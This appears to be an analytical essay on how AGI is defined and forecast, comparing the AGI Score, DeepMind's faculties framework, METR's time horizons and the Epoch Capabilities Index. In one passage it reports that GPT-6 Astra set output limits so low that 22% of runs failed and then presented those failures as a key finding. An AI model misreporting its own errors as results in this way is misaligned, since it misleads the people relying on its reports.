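Ordinary office work has been much harder for AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October how AI models did on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Epoch graded the models by the standards it uses for its own employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

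In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, a large difference in how well they did the work, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch tested different models from the one that found the proof, so we can't say that a single system did both. But GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that failed all of Epoch's tasks in October, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to the AGI Society.

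The gap is even wider for freelance work. In October 2025, the same month GPT-5 got an AGI Score of 57%, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project well enough for a paying client to accept. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, according to a reader's comment on Hong, Burnham and Bye's article.

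That gap has started to close. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about six times the original best result. Some of the gain may come from the researchers' upgrades to the software around the models.

Completion rates are low partly because a client usually needs everything to be right. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test with 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks. Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. If a task had 20 independent requirements, a model that met each one 84% of the time would complete about 3% of such tasks, and one that met each 97% of the time would complete 54%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how usable work could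 stay rare for years and then become common quickly. A forecaster who expected practical effects to rise in step with test scores would overestimate their growth in the first period and underestimate it in the second.

### Would a low component score explain the failures?

If the AGI Score covers everything that matters in a mind, a low score on one of its components should explain failures like these. Long-term memory storage is the obvious candidate, because a model starts each new session without the months of corrections that employees learn from, but it can't easily explain the charts. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, and it still produced a graph too crowded to read comfortably. The examples were available in the same session, so the model didn't need long-term memory to use them.

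In another task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A person might call this poor judgement, but judgement isn't one of the 47 skills. The closest matches are probably planning and adaptation, worth one point each, and GPT-5 already had the point for planning.

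In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted it to do. Understanding what someone wants sounds like theory of mind, for which GPT-5 got full marks. Either the newer model is worse at theory of mind, or stories about who knows what in a supermarket don't test the kind of understanding this work requires.

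Researchers could test such explanations by helping with one ability at a time:

| Failure | Possible cause | Help to give the model |
|---|---|---|
| Overcrowded chart | Visual processing | An accurate written description of how the chart looks |
| Output limit mistaken for a finding | On-the-spot reasoning | A note that the runs stopped at the limit |
| Missed details spread over many files | Working memory | The relevant passages, side by side |
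| Misread request | Theory of mind | A plain statement of what the user wants |

If the help fixes the work, the suspected ability was probably at fault. If Fable still makes a crowded chart when given a perfect description of the clutter, improving its vision won't solve the problem. The researchers would also need a comparison group that gets extra text of the same length but no relevant help, because any second attempt might improve the work. The note about the output limit nearly gives away the answer, so a success with it would be weaker evidence than a success with the passages.

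Another approach is to grade many models on the ten components and see whether the scores predict the models' results at work. Six models would be far too few, because an analyst who can choose ten weights could almost always reproduce six results exactly, even if the components had nothing to do with the work. The analyst would need to test the weights by predicting the results of models that weren't used to set them.

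It would also help to give Epoch's tasks to well-educated people who have never worked there. If these people failed too, the models' failures would be little evidence about whether they meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, because that definition leaves out specialist know-how. A model could then deserve a score of 100% and still not be worth hiring. As far as we know, nobody has run any of these tests.

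### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Several people say AGI is already here, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Early in 2026, *Nature* published an essay by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the essay relied largely on benchmark results and treated success on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as evidence of AGI.

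They reply that the term originally meant something more demanding. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On this view, an AGI has to cope reliably with new situations, and good results on a chosen set of tests aren't enough. In one study they cite, language models often reached the same verdicts as people on whether news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin, the models tended to answer confidently while people tended to hold back.

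Two of their other arguments are weaker. They object to defining AGI in economic terms, but then cite a forecast that AI will add no more than 0.66% to productivity over ten years. Small economic effects could also mean that companies are slow to adopt AI. In the other argument, they play down AI's mathematical proofs, partly because some of the problems it had solved were obscure. The invariant subspace problem, the subject of the newer proof, is not obscure. But the proof doesn't answer their complaint about reliability, and Epoch's results support that complaint.

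Gary Marcus signed both this reply and the AGI definition. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the definition to support their emphasis on reliability, but they also say that a list of chosen tasks can't establish general intelligence, and the definition is such a list. If a model scored 100% and still made strange mistakes in unfamiliar settings, it would be AGI under the definition but probably not by the reply's standard.

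Jensen Huang's and Greg Brockman's claims after the release of GPT-6 Astra are harder to assess because neither man defined AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If Brockman had used that definition, Astra's failures on Epoch's tasks would have been direct evidence against his claim.

The AGI Society responded by judging Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine has to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, AI has to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said in advance that completing eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Nobody had tried Astra directly on some of these tests. The AGI Society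 also found that no test is generally accepted, so anyone who wants a particular verdict can look for a test that gives it. OpenAI's own figures for Astra range from 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier to 41.4% on AutomationBench.

| Who | What they mean by AGI | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | Able to do many things it wasn't directly trained to do | Yes |
| Chen and co-authors (2026) | Broadly human-level performance, including on the Turing test | Yes |
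| Huang | Not stated | Yes |
| Brockman | Not stated | Yes, in his personal view |
| Ethan Mollick | As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost |
| Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus | Flexible and reliable in new situations | No |

Mollick gives his definition of AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Fable 5.2 impressed him by turning a small keyboard into a games console without instructions, but he still found areas where it was well behind people. He notes that his definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. Someone could therefore agree with him that AGI has almost arrived and still expect mass automation to be decades away.

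### What a fixed definition is good for

A fixed definition lets people forecast the same event, so their forecasts can be compared. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance to the event that Khoja puts at 50%. One common way to compare them is to square the gap between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Khoja's penalty is 0.25 either way, while the sceptic's is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, the better forecaster gets the lower average penalty. The penalties can't be compared if the sceptic's 10% was for a different event, such as machines replacing all workers.

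A published list of tasks also makes it harder to change the definition of AGI to suit a result. A critic can't add a requirement after a model passes, and a company can't announce AGI while its model still fails the memory tests. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine intelligence after every success, such as beating people at chess, so that machines never crossed it. Now the leading companies have been trying to erase that boundary.

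The AGI Score only partly prevents people from changing what counts as AGI after they see a result, because graders can change the tests they use for each task. It is still much better than having no definition until the result is known, or having none at all.

Even with a fixed definition, 100% may not be the right threshold. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", since there is no reason to think human intelligence is the maximum possible. That threshold makes sense for comparing machines with people, but it is less useful for predicting when AI will become dangerous.

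### Values in the choice of event

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI depends on what someone considers valuable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. A definition that leaves out physical tasks ranks thinking above skills such as caring for a patient or repairing a roof. Testing one system at a time treats intelligence as a trait of individuals, although people solve many of their hardest problems in groups.

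They wrote before the AGI Score existed, but the score involves similar choices. It gives ten points to hearing and none to programming, physical care or the ability to design a virus. A biosecurity official who tracked only the total could see it stay at 80% while models became far more dangerous.

Shared standards can also become hard to change. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of university rankings, which universities start to organise themselves around. If companies competed on AGI Scores, they might put more work into training systems in musical rhythm, which earns a point, than into training them to admit mistakes in a report, which doesn't. Governments might write the 100% threshold into law and then find that the danger they had in mind came at 75%. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether the best standard for judging risk would also be the best one for measuring progress,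 and there is no reason to assume it would.

Values affect which event people choose to forecast, but whether a model passes 95% on the AGI Score by a given date is still a question of fact, apart from disputes over grading. A forecast about the score can therefore be correct, but people are mistaken if they treat a forecast of one event as a forecast of all the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by listing the other types of AI, but they give a percentage only for AGI, and a percentage is much easier to put in a headline than a list of definitions. The forecasts that Khoja published with Richard Ren take a better approach, giving a separate probability for each ability. A biosecurity agency could ask for a similar forecast for Pandemic AI, with its own date and tests, without waiting for agreement on what AGI means.

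## Do other measures of AI progress give firmer ground for dates?

Other measures give firmer ground for estimating the pace of AI progress, but not for deciding when AGI has arrived. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) cover dozens of models released over several years, while the AGI Score covers two models. Neither METR's measure nor the ECI has a level that marks AGI, so a forecaster has to choose one, and that choice can move the forecast date by years. Google DeepMind has proposed a measure with a better human baseline than any of these, but the paper proposing it includes scores only for hypothetical systems.

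### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human thinking into ten parts, as Hendrycks's group does. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking, for example by noticing that an answer is only a guess. Executive functions include planning and flexibility. Speed isn't one of the ten because it depends partly on hardware, though the researchers would still measure it.

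They object that earlier measures, including the AGI Score, leave out parts of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people. They therefore propose giving the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to AI systems and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tests would be private, to keep them out of training data, and an outside body would audit them. For each faculty, a system's result would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

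The researchers publish this profile without combining its scores into a total, which avoids the disputes over weights and formulas. They describe two levels that a forecaster could use as an endpoint: outperforming the median person on all ten faculties, or reaching the 99th percentile on all of them.

Both levels are harder to reach than they sound. Suppose that people's scores follow bell curves and that any two faculties correlate at 0.5, about the usual figure for human abilities. Then only one adult in 11 would be above the median on all ten faculties, and about one in 100,000 would be in the top 1% on all ten. A system above the median on all ten would be a better all-rounder than most people.

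Percentiles are also awkward to extrapolate. If a system started two standard deviations below the human average and improved by one a year, it would outperform 2% of people at first, then 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. Its progress would seem to speed up and then slow down, even though it improved at a constant rate. A forecaster would do better to extrapolate the raw scores and convert them to percentiles at the end.

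Good tests don't yet exist for every faculty on the list. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to build tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. One entrant, zxsimon, describes winning the executive functions prize with a partner in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. The contest produced new tests, but a forecaster also needs results from real models released at different times, and the three profiles in DeepMind's paper all belong to hypothetical systems.

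### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues proposed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

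$P(\text{success}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. $H$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

For example, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, so that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. Its 80% horizon would be four hours, and its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. An employer who can't check the agent's work might care much more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

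The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Length alone doesn't determine which tasks it can do.

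The long series of results, which starts with models from 2019, is a great advantage for forecasters. An exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

The latest models' time horizons are harder to measure because METR (2026) had relatively few tasks that these models couldn't do, even after it enlarged the set in January 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours, according to Ramez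 Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

METR updated its tests in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on public models' ability to do AI research. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

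### Which errors matter for the date

Because horizons grow exponentially, even large errors in the horizon itself shift a forecast by relatively little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A large systematic error in those times could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast by only about five months. Even a factor of 13, the full width of the interval for Opus 4.6, moves it by about 15 months.

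An error in the growth rate matters far more, because it affects every later doubling. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and make the doubling time wrong.

The growth rate also depends on whether each doubling is equally difficult. Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular elsewhere, so the problem is greatest for forecasters who estimate the growth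 rate from models whose horizons were rising from two to 30 minutes.

Critics object more to the tasks than to the statistics. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the criticism that the tasks are contrived. Its tasks are well specified and a computer can score them, and agents do worse on messier work. METR also says its human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project.

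AI companies have begun to publish figures on how AI performs in real work. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both lengths doubled every four months, a forecaster who started from real work would get a date about 20 months later.

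Naam argues that the real-work horizon is growing much more slowly than that, citing OpenAI's data from June to October. But OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show fast growth. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones, so at a modest success rate of 23%, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

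Both findings could be right, since models may be getting much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones to reach 80% reliability. Success also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Before choosing a horizon, a forecaster needs to decide what work AI must be able to do by the forecast date, and how reliably.

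### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, a forecaster chooses a horizon $H^*$ that would count as the event and works out how many doublings separate it from the current horizon $H_0$. If each doubling takes $d$ months, the time needed is

$T = d \log_2(H^*/H_0)$

If each doubling instead takes a fraction $r$ of the time the previous one took, perhaps because AI is speeding up AI research, $n$ doublings take

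$T = d\,\dfrac{1-r^n}{1-r}$

Here is what these formulas give from an 80% horizon of four hours, taking a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000:

| Horizon chosen as the endpoint | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.4 | 38 months | 22 months | 17 months |
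| One working year | 9.0 | 63 months | 36 months | 24 months |
| Ten working years | 12.3 | 86 months | 49 months | 29 months |

Counting from early 2026, the dates run from the second half of 2027 to 2033. Nobody has established that any of these endpoints is AGI. For example, a system with a ten-year horizon on software tasks might still be unable to follow a conversation in a noisy room.

In the last column, the doubling times add up to at most 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the formula puts every endpoint within 40 months, even a horizon of a million years. No physical process can continue like that, and the formula includes no limit, so a model of this kind needs separate assumptions about computing power, electricity and how quickly research gets harder.

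The AI Futures Project, which builds forecasts this way, calls METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted by Witkin). Its original model relied heavily on AI speeding up its own improvement. Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that the December 2025 version added power shortages, delays in building data centres and limits on chip supply. Its typical dates were May 2031 for AI that can do software development almost by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence, both about four years later than before. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the model that one of METR's researchers built to forecast near-full automation of AI research.

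The project has since moved its forecast dates earlier, updating them again after METR reported in November 2026 that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he disagrees with the project, which gives at least even odds. Automating research is harder than automating software development, so the project's expected dates moved more than three years earlier in less than a year.

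Changing a forecast after new evidence is reasonable, but shifts of three or four years, first later and then earlier, show that a long series of results isn't enough to produce a stable date.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones score close to 100%. The ECI links many benchmarks together, so that a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 can share a scale even if they never took the same tests. In the usual form of this method, a model with capability $C$ has an expected score on a benchmark of

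$s = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$

where $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates models. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 150 and an $a$ of 0.1, a model at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 73% and one at 170 would score 88%.

The numbers have no natural zero or maximum. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

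| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

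The data Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026 cover well over 100 models. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning training. Extending this trend gives a top score of 168.8 in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for a new record-holder.

This record is long enough to check how well extrapolation works. Extending the trend for the older type of model to June 2026 gives about 144, but Fable 5 scored 162.5. A forecast from that trend would have been off by more than a year's progress at the new pace. The newer trend has done better so far. By mid-August 2026 no model in the data had beaten Fable 5, and the highest score was two points below the trend, which is about seven weeks of progress and well within the interval.

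The pace may have changed again. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to three times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case for an acceleration depends on unreleased models, since the results from public models could also fit a single jump followed by the old rate. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends on how long companies can keep raising their budgets.

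A steady rise in the index also doesn't mean that AI gets better by the same amount each year. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has an interval scale. The ECI and the time horizon illustrate this. Naam's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which agrees well with METR's figure. The same progress is therefore linear when measured by the ECI but grows exponentially when measured by the time horizon, and the data give no reason to treat either scale as the true one.

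Lewis's argument weakens claims about magnitude more than it weakens forecasts. A forecaster can predict when the index will reach 180 without knowing whether the step from 170 to 180 is as big as the step from 160 to 170. But the forecaster still has to explain why reaching 180 matters.

### The four measures compared

| | AGI Score | DeepMind's framework | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
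| Unit | Points that the authors assigned to tasks | Percentage of adults outperformed on each faculty | Time a skilled person needs | Points on a scale that two models fix |
| Real models scored | Two | None in its paper | Dozens, since 2019 | More than 100, since 2023 |
| Human baseline | Human results for some tasks | Representative adults taking every test | Professionals timed on most tasks | None |
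| Level that marks AGI | 100% | Candidates at the median and the 99th percentile | None | None |
| Record as a predictor | Too few scores to test | Too few scores to test | Growth continued, but sped up | Older trend fell far short by June 2026 |

The time horizon and the ECI are better for measuring how fast AI is improving, while the AGI Score is better for identifying which abilities AI still lacks. The AGI Score also comes with an endpoint, whereas a forecaster using the ECI has to choose one and could pick 180 or 200 to match a date that already seemed right.

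### Can the measures be combined?

One way to estimate a date is to take the endpoint from the AGI Score and the pace from the ECI. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the AGI Score rose by 30 points and the ECI by 23.8, so one AGI point corresponds to about 0.8 ECI points. If that rate held, a score of 95% would correspond to an ECI of about 180. Epoch AI's trend, extended beyond its last published date, reaches that level in September 2027. If the AGI Score follows a logistic curve instead, 95% corresponds to an ECI of about 200, which the trend reaches in February 2029. If the ECI rose at twice its current pace from January 2027, the dates would be May 2027 and January 2028.

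The dates are earlier than those from the AGI Score alone because the ECI has risen faster since 2024 than it did on average between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The ECI is useful here because two AGI Scores are too few to reveal a change in pace. But the conversion from ECI to AGI Score still relies on two models. GPT-4's ECI score is uncertain by several points, and moving it from one end of its interval to the other shifts the straight-line date from May 2027 to March 2028.

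A worse problem is that a model can gain ECI points by getting better at mathematics and programming, which can't add anything to GPT-5's AGI Score. The exchange rate would then be unreliable between 57% and 95%, the range a forecaster needs it for. Grading Claude Fable 5 could test the exchange rate, since its predicted AGI Score is about 72% in both versions of the calculation. To reach 72% without improving on GPT-5's long-term memory or speed, Fable 5 would need 15 of the 20 points that GPT-5 was missing in other areas.

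Another idea is to place people on the ECI by having them take its benchmarks. This would give the index a human baseline, but probably not a clear endpoint for a forecast. A typical adult might solve simple visual puzzles that a model can't, yet fail nearly every question in graduate-level physics. The index uses one number to predict a test-taker's score on every benchmark, and no single number would fit such a person well. Their score would depend mostly on which benchmarks Epoch AI happened to include.

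It makes more sense to keep the measures separate and require a system to pass more than one. A forecaster could define the event as a system reaching an 80% time horizon of one working month and scoring above the human median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties. The time horizon would give evidence about the pace of progress, and the faculties would keep a system that programs brilliantly but has no memory from counting as AGI. If the forecaster gives a 60% chance that a system will reach the horizon by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that a system that reaches it will also pass on every faculty, the chance of the whole event is 30%.

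Years of data support the 60%, at least in part. The 50% is still a judgement about abilities such as memory and attention, and more points on METR's chart won't improve it. Improving it would take several years of results from real models on DeepMind's tests or on the AGI Score's ten components.
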